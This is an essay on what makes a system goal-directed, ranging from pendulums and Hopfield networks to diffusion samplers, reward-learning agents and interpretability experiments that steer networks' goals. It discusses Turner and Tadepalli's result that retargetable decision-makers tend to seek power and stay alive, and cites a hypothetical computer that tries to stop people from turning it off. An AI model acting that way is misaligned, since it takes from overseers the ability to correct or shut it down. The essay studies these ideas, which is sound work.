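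Systems that tend towards a steady state, such as a marble in a bowl or a pendulum slowing to rest, are plastic and persistent, but nobody thinks they have goals. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. Solving it requires a condition that excludes these systems but not the regulation of water in an animal's blood, which also maintains a steady state.

Bedau considers two ways to avoid the task. The first is to accept that marbles and pendulums have goals. Nearly every physical process would then have a goal, and the concept would no longer distinguish anything. Faulty systems would also get the wrong goals, because a broken regulator persistently maintains the wrong state. The second is to say that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it tends towards. But there are probably living things that nobody has discovered,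 and they have goals that nobody takes an interest in. Nor does a marble gain a goal because someone cares deeply about whether it returns to the bottom of its bowl.

### Nagel's condition and Bedau's pendulums

The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to solve the problem by requiring independent variables. Two variables are independent if, within limits, any value of one can occur at the same moment as any value of the other. Nagel did not make entirely clear which variables have to be independent, so Bedau tests several versions of the requirement. His standard example of a real goal-directed system is the one that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90 percent water. In his simplified account, the kidneys remove water from the blood, the muscles release water into it, and both change their rates when the concentration drifts.

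The simplest version, S1, requires at least two independent variables to govern the system. Bedau grants that this excludes a marble in a bowl and an ordinary pendulum, but this is doubtful. The particle in Sommerer's valley can have any velocity at any position, so on a natural reading, position and velocity already give the simplest system two independent variables. Bedau's own objection uses slightly more complicated pendulums. A rubber pendulum hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with air temperature. A balloon pendulum hangs from a balloon that rises and sinks with air pressure, so gravity's pull on it varies slightly. Temperature and air pressure are independent of gravity, so both pendulums pass S1, but changing a pendulum's length or altitude at random does not give it a goal.

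In both of these pendulums, only gravity brings the weight back. S2 therefore requires at least two independent restoring forces, as when the kidneys and muscles both regulate the blood. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel weight and a magnet beneath it. Gravity and magnetism both pull the weight back to the lowest point, but the pendulum still has no goal.

S3 adds that the restoring forces must be coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and the magnet do not work together. Unfortunately, it also excludes the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the concentration of water and not to each other.

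S4 instead requires whatever pushes the system off course to be independent of whatever brings it back. This rules out a marble in a bowl, because the slope at the marble's position fixes the force that pulls it back. But it also rules out a healthy animal, because the further the animal's blood drifts from 90 percent water, the more its kidneys and muscles have to do to correct it. A system whose correction did not depend on the disturbance would not be persistent, so S4 excludes most of the systems it was meant to describe.

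### A governor and a broken bowl

Nagel responded with S5, which has an exception for connections that the system itself creates. His example was the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, two weights on spinning arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. Speed and spread are connected because of how the machine is put together, and no law of nature connects them when the parts are separate.

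Bedau replies that the same is true of the bowl. If we smash it or slice off its sides, nothing balances the forces on the marble. The marble's steadiness therefore also depends on how someone arranged the parts, so the marble passes S5.

This is the least convincing of his counterexamples. A disconnected governor can still spin, and its arms still have some spread, so something remains that can vary independently of the engine's speed, whereas a smashed bowl no longer supplies a restoring force. Nagel could tighten S5 to require that the correcting part still exists and can still vary when disconnected from the part it corrects. A marble in a bowl would then fail, but a thermostat would pass, since its switch can still be on or off at any room temperature after the wire to the heater is cut.

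But the tightened condition doesn't exclude a Hopfield network. If we cut the connections between its neurons, every neuron still has a value, and any combination of values can occur. When a neuron flips, the others correct it only because they are connected to it. So even if we repair S5 against Bedau's objection, it admits a system that few people would say has a goal.

A final condition, S6, requires that the causal connection between disturbance and correction not be "simple and direct". Bedau answers with an absurd machine in which a steel weight hangs from a rubber band beneath a balloon, over an electromagnet, and the whole assembly is attached to the weight of another pendulum. The machine sits in a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the chamber's temperature, which changes the length of the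 rubber band. These causal connections are long and complicated, but they do not give the pendulum a goal.

Bedau concludes that having a goal differs qualitatively from merely behaving as if one had a goal, so adding variables or complexity to a system will never give it one. His examples support this for complexity but are less effective against Flint, who measures how many disturbances a system can overcome. The cars on the Golden Gate Bridge make the pendulum more complicated without helping it overcome any disturbance, so they would not move it up Flint's scale. Refuting six conditions also does not prove that a seventh would fail, and Bedau relies on a more general argument in another paper to show that.

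### Bedau's appeal to value

Bedau proposes that what marbles and pendulums lack is value. A woodpecker's hunt for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor that steadies an engine benefits the engine's users. But a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anything.

He tests the idea by adding a benefit without changing the physics. Suppose an animal has a balance organ that works like a marble in a bowl, and it stays upright by keeping the marble at the bottom. Or suppose people put a marble in a bowl on various surfaces to test how stable those surfaces are. In both cases, the marble moves exactly as before, but it now has a function and belongs to a larger system with goals.

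When Bedau calls something good for a creature, he means that it promotes the creature's own interests, whatever anyone else thinks of them. Water is good for a plant, even though it has no attitude towards water. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a continual supply of water, but the water is not good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool has no interests. Bedau admits that fully explaining why plants have interests and whirlpools do not would require a theory of value, which he does not provide.

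Bedau answers three objections. The first is that the marble acquires a function because it has become part of a complex system, and the benefit is irrelevant. He replies that a solar system can be just as complex and can also contain something that settles like a marble in a bowl, but nothing in it need have a goal. The second is that value exists only in the minds of observers, in which case goals would too. He replies that his theory says only that goals and values go together, so people who believe that we project values onto the world can say the same about goals. He adds that investigation can settle whether a plant is healthy, which is a much less controversial question than whether an act is just. The third is that the theory is circular if we explain what is good for a thing by its natural function. He replies that nobody has to accept that account of goodness, and that two concepts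 can clarify each other even if each is partly defined by the other.

The theory has a more serious problem with Flint's robot. If a stray change reverses a sign in its code, as Flint imagines, the robot carries the ball uphill as skilfully as it once carried it down. Nobody benefits from this. Bedau allows for systems that do no good if someone believed or intended them to be useful, but nobody intended this behaviour either. He would have to say that the robot lost its goal when the sign changed. It seems much more natural to say that it now has a different one. Tugby cites a similar example from the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, in which a weapon turns out to be organized so that it kills innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions.

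Value also does little to distinguish the five test cases. A picture generator and a thermostat both benefit the people who use them. Even a ball in a valley can be useful to someone looking for the lowest point. Bedau offers value only as a necessary condition, and all five systems can meet it, so they must differ in some other way.

### Goals that nobody reaches

Plasticity and persistence can also exclude too much. As Tugby explains, both are about reaching an outcome, but many creatures pursue goals that they never reach. A cat may crouch at a mousehole when no mouse ever comes out. We can't always say that the cat would have caught a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby points out that if the cat's owner would have distracted it with salmon as soon as the mouse appeared, the cat would not have caught the mouse, even though catching one was its goal all along. If we add "unless something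 prevents it" without saying what counts as preventing it, we are saying only that the cat would succeed unless it failed.

The cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream if one had been nearby. Its dispositions lead to mice in some circumstances and to cream in others, so we cannot tell from them which of the two it is crouching there for. Bedau's theory gives no answer either, if both would be good for the cat. Tugby thinks we may have to accept goal-directedness as a real property that explains such dispositions but cannot be defined in terms of them. If so, the basin and attractor are evidence of a goal but do not make up the goal.

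### Flames and hurricanes

Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics and complex systems, defends a more demanding version of the attractor view in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*. He proposes that a goal is a far-from-equilibrium attractor. A system far from thermodynamic equilibrium keeps going only because energy or matter flows through it. He argues that defining goals this way explains plasticity, persistence and the other usual signs of a goal, since a system automatically compensates for any disturbance that leaves it in the same basin.

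The condition does exclude the standard counterexamples. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* uses a pendulum at rest as its example of an equilibrium state, and the pendulum will stay at rest without any supply of energy. So will a marble that has settled in a bowl. But a room kept warm by a thermostat in winter needs constant heating, and an animal needs food.

Flames are also far from equilibrium. A candle flame's heat melts and vaporises wax, and the vapour burns and produces more heat. Whether a match or a lighter starts the flame, it soon settles into the same shape. It bends and recovers if someone blows on it gently, but a harder breath pushes it out of its basin of attraction and it goes out. A hurricane draws heat from warm seawater, and it can weaken as it crosses an island and strengthen again on the other side. Both are plastic and persistent within limits, and energy flows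 through both. Bedau's whirlpool is another example, as long as the tap is running.

Resilience, another part of Heylighen's account, might exclude them. He argues that attractors "with the necessary degree of resilience" tend to form in complex networks of chemical reactions, and that the resulting self-maintaining organizations are a model of the first goal-directed systems. Perhaps flames are not resilient enough. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, use a mathematical theory of when reaction networks can maintain themselves. They prefer it to older models of mutually promoting chemicals because those tend to be too unstable and too dependent on their surroundings. But if resilience is the criterion, we again have a scale without a clear threshold, and a hurricane that lasts two weeks outlives many microbes.

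A flame also differs from a living cell in that it uses up the wax it depends on. Deacon and García-Valdecasas's *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* starts from this tendency of self-organizing processes to undermine themselves. It describes how such processes can be linked so that each provides conditions that both support and limit the other, and together they suppress the tendency. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* treats goals as temporary attractors in an organism's sensing and movement, and connects them to how the organism keeps itself going. A lone flame would probably fail a test based on self-maintenance. So would a thermostat and the robot in the valley, since neither does anything to keep itself in existence.

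Being far from equilibrium is also a poor test for computer programs. A computer uses electricity whatever it is running, so a Hopfield network on a laptop is part of a system far from equilibrium. So is a simulation of a ball in a valley, although the real ball at rest is not. The simulated ball would therefore pass the test and the real one would fail it, even though they have the same dynamics.

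### Acting ahead of events

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) rejects attractors as a sufficient condition for agency. It calls persistence and the restoration of an attractor "too permissive", and points out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable. It argues that the source of the standard of success is what matters. A cell's own organization makes staying alive its standard of success, whereas a thermostat's target comes from the people who make or use it.

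They distinguish autonomy, goal-directedness and agency, which others often conflate. A system is autonomous if it produces and repairs the structures that keep its own processes going, as a cell does with its enzymes and membrane. It is goal-directed if it also steers towards states in which it can survive. An agent must also anticipate what may happen and adjust in advance how it senses and acts on its environment, using an internal organization that it produces and revises itself. A candle flame is not autonomous, because burning does not make or repair the wick. A system that only restores itself after a disturbance can be goal-directed, but it is not an agent.

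To make anticipation measurable, they propose an index that compares two attempts to predict what a system will do:

AMI = L(action | sensing, environment, history, viability) − L(action | the same, plus internal variables)

AMI stands for anticipatory modulation index, L is the prediction error, and viability means the conditions the system needs to survive. The internal variables are those that may carry information about the future. If knowing them makes the system's actions easier to predict, the index is positive.

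For a simple thermostat, the index should be zero, because anyone who knows the room's temperature and whether the heater was already on can predict exactly what the switch will do. A more advanced model might start heating at five because it predicts that someone will be home at six. That internal forecast helps explain why it switched on, so the index could be positive. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not want to count such a device as an agent. They accept that no single measure is sufficient, so they also require an experiment in which researchers disrupt the internal variables and check whether this reduces the system's ability to secure its own survival more than similar damage elsewhere does.

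A separate index measures how far the system maintains its own "interpreters", the parts that turn signals into action. It is the share of these parts that the system itself produces or maintains, weighted by how much each matters for survival. If a system has three interpreters with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and maintains only the first, it scores 0.5. A thermostat that depends on a factory and a repairer for all its interpreters scores zero, however good its forecasts are.

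These are proposals for experiments, and López-Díaz and Gershenson have not yet shown that the indices separate agents from other systems in practice. The results would also depend on which variables a researcher calls internal and where they draw the system's boundary, which is why the proposal includes tests with several choices.

The theory excludes the ball, the flame and the thermostat, but it also excludes the robot, which was supposed to be the clear example of an agent, because its goal comes from a programmer and it cannot rebuild its own circuits. López-Díaz and Gershenson are describing biological agency, and they leave open that an artificial system could qualify if it maintained itself in the same way. Their two requirements can be separated when comparing agents with convergent systems. A robot that sees a wall ahead and goes round it before touching it is anticipating, whoever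 built or repairs it, whereas a ball changes direction only when it hits the wall.

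## Whether the system can be given a new goal

The reversed sign in the robot's code illustrates retargetability, the last of Flint's three measures, because this microscopic change gives the system a different target set and leaves it just as robust.

*The ground of optimization* compares how easily three systems can be given a new goal. A robot that moves a vase to a certain place is the easiest, because changing a few memory registers changes its target location. A ball in a valley is the hardest, since in general no microscopic change will make it roll somewhere else. A tree is in between, because making it grow towards a shape with different leaves would require editing the genetic code in all of its cells at once.

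How easily a tree can be retargeted depends on when its DNA is edited. A tree grown from seed starts as a single fertilised cell, and an edit to that cell's DNA passes to all the cells that descend from it. At that stage, the tree may be about as easy to retarget as the robot.

The change also has to last. A slight push will send a ball balanced on the hump between Sommerer's two wells into one of them, but this does not retarget the ball, because both wells remain and a later push can send it into the other. A robot with a new destination in its memory, by contrast, will return the vase to the new place even if someone carries it to the old one.

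Retargetability separates the robot from the ball, but some very simple systems are retargetable too. A thermostat turned from 18 to 21 degrees holds the room at 21 as reliably as it held it at 18, provided that the heater is strong enough. In Flint's square-root program, replacing the 2 with a 3 makes the estimate settle on √3 instead of √2. The basin hardly changes, since the estimate now diverges from starting values beyond about 22.43 rather than 22.41.

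### Turner and Tadepalli's definition

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) formally define a related property in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to know when most settings of a decision procedure lead to the same kind of decision, such as staying alive.

The main example comes from the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him at once, or right, where he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Let A be the set that contains only death, and B the set that contains the two fruits. The parameter θ lists how much the agent values each outcome, and f(A | θ) is the probability that it chooses an outcome in A. Suppose the agent always chooses the outcome it values most. If θ gives death a value of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, the agent chooses death. If we swap the values of death and the cherry, it chooses the cherry.

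A decision procedure f is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ, a fixed way of rearranging the entries of θ, such that for every θ:

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ).

Swapping death with the cherry meets this condition, and so does swapping death with the apple. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if n permutations meet it and never produce the same parameter twice, then among all the rearrangements of any θ, those that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to one. Of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in the example, two make death the best outcome and four make one of the fruits the best. Turner and Tadepalli describe the result as a tendency to seek power because Pac-Man keeps more options open by staying alive.

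The definition concerns whether rearranging a parameter can reverse a choice. Unlike Flint's criterion, it sets no limit on the size of the change and does not require the system to overcome any disturbance. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random is retargetable from death to fruit, because its probability of choosing fruit is always two thirds, so it never has a preference for death to reverse. An agent that always chooses death is not retargetable from death to fruit, but it is retargetable from fruit to death, because it never has a preference for fruit to reverse.

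Even a rolling ball can satisfy the definition. Suppose a ball starts at a random point on a hilly circular track, and θ lists the track's height at each point. Rotating the list by half a turn moves every hollow to the opposite side, so a ball that usually stopped in the left half now usually stops in the right half. The ball is therefore retargetable from left to right, but retargeting it requires rebuilding the entire track.

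For systems that learn, the definition describes the training process rather than the system it produces. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Turner and Tadepalli treat the reward function as θ and ask how the trained policy will behave. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the first room contains a key, and a sword lies several rooms away. If the key earns more reward than the sword, a training method that explores well enough to find both may produce a policy that stays in the first room. Swapping the two rewards will make it produce a policy that leaves to get the sword. DQN, an older method, explores too poorly to leave the first room whatever the rewards are, so it is not retargetable in this way.

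The definition therefore partly measures how effective the training is. It does not show that anyone can redirect the finished policy, because changing the reward after training has no effect on the policy.

### Retargeting a Hopfield network

Suppose we want the four-neuron network to store q = (1, −1, 1, −1) instead of p = (1, 1, −1, −1). Each coupling (the weight between two neurons) then has to equal q_i q_j instead of p_i p_j. The patterns differ in neurons 2 and 3, so the four couplings that connect one of those neurons to neuron 1 or 4 change sign. The other two, between neurons 2 and 3 and between neurons 1 and 4, stay the same.

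If the new pattern differs from the old one in k of N neurons, k(N − k) couplings change sign. Two random patterns differ in about half of their neurons, so in a network of 1,000 neurons, switching from one to the other typically changes the sign of about 250,000 of the 499,500 couplings. Changing even one neuron of the pattern flips 999 couplings. By this measure, a large Hopfield network resembles a grown tree, because its target is spread over the whole system.

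A much simpler way to retarget the network is to leave the couplings alone and give each neuron a bias, a constant input added to what it receives from the others. Suppose each bias has strength 4 and the sign of that neuron's value in q. The other three neurons contribute at most 3 in either direction, so each neuron takes its value in q the next time it updates. The new pattern becomes the only attractor, and all sixteen states lead to it, whereas only five led reliably to p. The four biases therefore retarget the network and make it more robust. In a network of 1,000 neurons with one stored pattern, 1,000 biases of strength 1,000 would have the same effect.

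However, these biases work by overpowering the memory. Each bias sets the final value of one neuron, and the network would reach the same state if we cut every coupling. Once the network is in q, the couplings push each neuron towards the opposite value, so removing any one bias makes its neuron flip. Whoever chooses the biases has to know the entire end state in advance.

Now suppose that only neurons 2 and 3 have biases, of −4 and +4. They take the values −1 and +1, as they do in q. Neuron 1 then receives −2 − s_4, which is always negative, and neuron 4 receives 2 − s_1, which is always positive. The network ends up in (−1, −1, 1, 1), the mirror image of p, from every starting state. This time the couplings set the values of neurons 1 and 4, but they could only do so because the mirror image was already an attractor.

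An edit that spells out the end state therefore differs from one that specifies only a goal and leaves the system to find the means. The robot's new destination takes two or three numbers, which contain no instructions for moving its joints or getting past a wall. The robot has to work those out, and the answer depends on where it starts. If we required edits to specify only a goal, changing the four biases would no longer count as giving the system a new one.

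Some systems that are not agents still meet the stricter requirement. Changing the 2 to a 3 in the square-root program poses a new problem without supplying the answer, 1.732. Turning up a thermostat sets a new temperature without specifying when the heater should switch on. Some larger Hopfield networks can also solve a stated problem by settling into a stable state.

### Prompts and guidance in diffusion samplers

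A diffusion sampler is even easier to retarget. In a text-to-image system, the network that estimates the noise takes an encoded description c as an extra input, so its estimate becomes ε_θ(x_t, t, c). Changing "dog" to "cat" in the prompt moves the sampler towards pictures of cats without changing its weights. The prompt doesn't specify any of the 786,432 numbers in a 512 by 512 pixel colour picture, so the sampler has to determine them all, and it produces different cats from different noise.

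Classifier guidance can retarget a sampler that takes no prompt. It uses a second network, a classifier, which estimates the probability p(y | x_t) that a noisy image x_t belongs to class y. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t).

The left side is the score for images of class y, and the first term on the right is the sampler's ordinary score. To aim for class y, the sampler only has to add the classifier's slope at each step. People often multiply that slope by a number greater than 1, which makes the images fit the class more closely but reduces their variety.

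The data set containing only −1 and +1 makes the effect easy to calculate. The ordinary score at noise variance s was (tanh(x/s) − x)/s. An exact classifier gives the label "+1" a probability of (1 + tanh(x/s))/2, and the slope of its logarithm is (1 − tanh(x/s))/s. The hyperbolic tangents cancel when we add the two, which leaves

(1 − x)/s.

This always points towards +1. The same calculation for the label "−1" gives (−1 − x)/s, which always points towards −1. At x = 0.3 and s = 4, the unguided sampler had a 54 percent chance of finishing at +1, but the guided one is certain to finish at the labelled point. Changing the label moves the target from one end to the other, and the basin is the whole line in both cases. This meets Flint's criterion, yet few people would say the label had turned the sampler into an agent.

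One could object that a prompt is only a starting condition. In the discussion thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a contributor argues that raw language models are less like optimizers because they do radically different things when the prompt changes. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, by contrast always tries to win. The contributor treats being easy to redirect as evidence against a system being an optimizer, whereas for Flint it may point towards agency.

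The two views disagree only about where the prompt belongs. If every possible prompt is part of the basin, a text-to-image sampler has no particular target. If the prompt is a fixed part of the machinery, the sampler has a target that we can easily change. The same choice arises for the robot, since we could describe it as a machine that ends up in different places depending on what its registers contain. Any reason this gives for disqualifying the sampler therefore applies to the robot too.

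Samplers correct late changes badly, but that does not help either, because Flint's criterion only requires the altered system to be as robust as the original. A weak optimizing system can therefore pass if the altered version is equally weak.

A sampler can also be directed only towards outcomes it has learned. In the two-value example, no label will make it finish at 0.5. But trained robot controllers have similar limits. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) reports tests of ways to steer a simulated running robot's fixed policy towards new goals. Steering improved performance on goals that the policy's training supported, but every adaptive method did worse when the new goal was to move in reverse.

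### Agents whose goals are hard to change

A classifier can also change a system permanently. *Behavior Uncloning* (2026) describes a way to retrain robot policies that choose movements with a diffusion sampler. One part of the training keeps the policy imitating examples of the desired behaviour. The other uses a fixed classifier to redirect the policy in situations where it would have behaved in an undesired way. The engineers then discard the classifier. The new preference is in the policy's weights, so no separate guidance signal remains to be switched.

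It would be odd if a robot became less of an agent when its goal moved from an input into its weights. Suppose an engineer protects Flint's robot against faults by storing the destination in 1,001 separate computers and having the motors follow the majority. Changing the destination in one computer now has no effect, and retargeting the robot requires changing at least 501 of them. By Flint's measure, the robot has moved down to the level of the tree. Yet it still finds the ball, lifts it over walls and carries it to the bottom.

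AlphaGo has only one goal and cannot be instructed to pursue another, but this does not seem to affect whether it is an agent when it plays. Humans are certainly agents, yet nobody knows of a microscopic change to the brain that would give a person a chosen new ambition while leaving their abilities intact.

A defender of the criterion could reply that such a change may exist even if nobody can find it, and that perhaps altering a few connections in a brain would be enough. This is possible, but it makes the test almost useless, because we could never conclude from a failed search that a system was not retargetable. The robot with 1,001 computers also remains a counterexample, since we know how it works and why small changes to its stored destination fail.

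Retargetability is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for agency, but it can be useful evidence about how a system works. If a small edit changes a system's destination and its movements change to suit, then some part of the system probably represents the destination and the rest uses that representation. Several groups have looked for such parts in trained networks.

### Editing a maze-solving network

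*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind on a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves a mouse through mazes. Other researchers had trained the network with the cheese always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the empty top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between them, three measures of distance predicted its choice 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese".

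About halfway through, the network computes 128 channels. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, called activations, that corresponds roughly to the maze. The researchers looked at the channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those channels with ones from other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision point in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place. So these channels mostly carried the location of the cheese.

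Next, the researchers tried to choose the mouse's destination. They set one of 32,768 activations to a large positive value, at the grid position matching where they wanted the mouse to go. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. The edit specified only the destination, and the network still worked out the route, as the robot would if its destination were changed.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese and aimed the mouse at every open square in turn. They calculated the probability of each move on the direct path to the square and took the geometric mean. On 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are per-move probabilities, not success rates. At a mean of 0.647 per move, the chance of following a ten-move path without deviating is only about 1.3 percent.

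Putting real cheese on a square drew the mouse there more strongly than any of the edits did. The network must therefore have had other ways of tracking the cheese, and Mini and colleagues describe its representation of the goal as redundant and distributed. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the path to the top right corner. The experiment meets Flint's criterion only in part, because the mouse did not pursue its new destination as robustly as the old one.

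### Changing the route or the next move

Later experiments achieved higher success rates, but some changed something other than the goal. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found directions in its activations that corresponded to the player's future movements onto each square, and others for future pushes of boxes. They added these directions to the activations to try to make the network take a longer route than it normally would. They marked squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and marked the start of the long route with which way to move.

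The researchers tested this on 200 levels of each of two types, made by rotating and reflecting 25 original designs. An attempt counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the longer route. When they redirected the player's path, 90 to 99 percent of attempts succeeded, depending on which of three layers they edited. Edits in random directions of similar size succeeded about 30 percent of the time. When they redirected a box's route, 56, 73 and 81 percent of attempts succeeded in the three layers, compared with 32, 31 and 4 percent for random directions. In every successful attempt, the boxes still reached their targets, so the edits had changed the route but not the goal.

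In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the same type of network and found that individual channels stored its future moves. They edited these channels on 10,000 moves from ordinary levels to try to make the network choose a different next move. This worked 88.1 percent of the time when they edited the channels for the paths of boxes and the player, and 99.7 percent when they edited a group of channels that holds only the immediate next move.

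The second figure is more impressive as a demonstration of control but is weaker evidence about goals. Those channels feed almost directly into the choice of move, so editing them can change the next move without changing the system's goal.

### Language models and robots

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a maze written out as text and asked it to move to a marked square. They could give it a new destination by changing the text. When they swapped the starting square and the goal, they found no statistically significant difference in how well the model navigated. This is close to a direct test of Flint's requirement that the altered system be equally robust, though the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that performance was identical.

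When the maze contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, perhaps because keys are usually useful in games. This tendency came from training, as did the tendency to go to the empty corner in the cheese maze, and changing the goal stated in the text did not remove it.

Changing the model's goal by editing its activations was much harder than changing it in the prompt. A classifier trained on the activations could find the goal, although it often marked neighbouring squares too. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced activations with ones from a maze where the goal or the player was elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in all layers at once, either at the words that described the maze or just before the answer. Replacing the information about the maze in every layer is similar to showing the model another maze.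 So even if a goal is easy to change in the prompt and easy to read from the activations, there may be no single place in the model where a small edit would change it.

Robot experiments have had mixed results. *ManipScope* (2026) describes an exploratory test on a robot policy that forms internal forecasts. Replacing the forecast for one goal with the forecast for another changed the robot's commanded movements. But in the only two comparisons where the forecasts clearly showed different target objects, the movements shifted about 4.4 millimetres away from the new target, relative to the old one. This shows that an edit can change what a robot does without giving it the intended goal. Both comparisons came from the same starting arrangement, so they do not show that forecasts never influence the goal.

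*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports a much clearer success. Its robots run on models that turn camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own state into movements. The researchers broke the models' activations down into features, which are recurring patterns that stand for things such as an object or the position of the gripper. They then told a robot to put one object in a basket and edited a few features at the word for that object to make the robot choose another.

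The experiment used three pairs of objects, such as an apple and a banana, and 60 trials with the objects and basket in random positions. After edits to an average of 2.3 features, the robot chose the substituted object in every trial and put it in the basket in 93.3 percent of them. With an older method of finding features, it chose the substituted object in 88.3 percent of trials and put it in the basket in 75 percent, after edits to an average of 2.5 features. The newer method doesn't necessarily require a smaller edit, because each of its features can contain several numbers, while each older feature contains only one.

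Because the positions varied, the edit could not have specified the movements, so the robot had to work out how to reach and carry the new object. This experiment fits Flint's example of a robot with a new destination in its memory better than the maze experiment does. The edit also resembles changing a prompt, since it acts on the noun in the instruction and replaces one object the robot can already handle with another.

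## Whether it steers the world outside itself

A robot that puts a banana in a basket moves something outside itself. A Hopfield network that recalls a pattern changes only its own neurons, and an image sampler changes only the numbers that make up its picture. Whether a system moves something outside itself may therefore be another way to tell agents from attractor networks. To apply this criterion, we have to know where a system ends. We also have to distinguish steering from mere influence, since a laptop running a Hopfield network warms the desk beneath it.

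### Two senses of "optimizer"

Joar Skalse points out in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) that people use “optimizer” for two kinds of system. One kind solves a computational optimization problem. A linear program solver, for example, finds the largest value a weighted sum can take while its variables stay within certain limits. The other kind pushes its environment in a particular direction, as humans do.

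Skalse argues that running an optimization algorithm and steering the environment are separate properties, and that a system can have either without the other. If someone connected a linear program solver to the controls of a video game, we would have no reason to expect it to win. Conversely, a simple reinforcement learning program may consist of little more than a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. It learns to push its environment reliably in one direction, but Skalse says that it runs no internal optimization algorithm. This is debatable, because picking the largest entry in a row of the table is a very small search.

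A Hopfield network is an optimizer only in the computational sense, because it finds a low-energy state without moving anything outside itself towards a target. The robot in the valley does move things outside itself towards a target, so it is an optimizer in the environmental sense.

Skalse compares two computers to answer the objection that a solver also optimizes at least a tiny part of its environment, since a computer's memory is part of the physical world. One computer solves linear programs very quickly, while the other solves them and also tries to prevent people from turning it off. Only the second is optimizing the state of the machine it runs on, even if the first is the better solver.

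One commenter argues that steering the world means systematically bringing about a certain state of it, whereas any running program changes the world somehow. This seems right, since a laptop running a solver warms the desk without keeping it at any particular temperature. The commenter was replying to someone who had claimed that every solver optimizes its environment, because running an algorithm rearranges matter.

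A system can move from one category to the other without any change to its algorithm. One commenter imagines encoding how the world works as a logical formula and using a very powerful solver to find actions that would achieve some goal. The commenter is inclined to call the solver an optimizer in the computational sense if it only finds the plan, but it seems to be an optimizer in both senses if it also acts on the plan.

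### Selection and control

Abram Demski draws a similar distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019), based partly on whether a system can try its options before committing to one. Simulated annealing, a common optimization algorithm, repeatedly builds and evaluates candidate solutions, and only the one it finally outputs matters. Demski calls this selection. A heat-seeking missile cannot go back and try another path, and each turn affects which turns it can make later. Demski calls this control.

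Success is much easier to measure for selection. The possible solutions and their scores are given, so we can compare the algorithm's output with a random candidate. To judge the missile, we have to imagine the other paths it might have flown and decide how it would have flown without guidance.

Demski also considers when a controller becomes an agent. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or means of acting. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it, and a plant resembles a very complex thermostat. A guided missile may use a simple model to track its target. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well, but it uses selection internally, examining many moves before choosing one. Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere in this list before the chess program, but doesn't say exactly where.

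A diffusion sampler has features of both. Nobody uses the half-finished pictures, so only the final output matters, as in selection. But the sampler follows a single path instead of comparing several finished pictures, and each step depends on the one before, much as in a missile's flight. The main difference from the missile is that the sampler corrects only what is in its own memory.

Demski is not sure that the distinction between selection and control divides objects into two kinds. He considers defining control as optimization in which every outcome matters as it happens. But by that definition, evolution by natural selection looks more like control, even though he regards it as an obvious case of selection. He suggests that the two terms may describe different ways of analysing the same object. For example, we can study a chess program from outside as a player in a particular game,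 or from inside as a search through possible moves.

### Optimization at a distance

John Wentworth (2022), in *Optimization at a Distance*, proposes to consider only systems that optimize things far away from themselves. Otherwise, we could draw a boundary around a rock, call everything that crosses the boundary an action, and say that the rock "wants" to do whatever it does and always succeeds. Distance here means the number of intermediate steps of cause and effect, such as the many events between planning a party and the party itself. A commenter puts the idea more simply, saying that a messy room is more likely to become tidy if we put a person in it, but not if we put a rock in it.

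One difficulty is that we can translate any goal about a distant outcome X into a goal about the system's own actions A. We give each action a score equal to the average value of the outcomes it would lead to:

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)].

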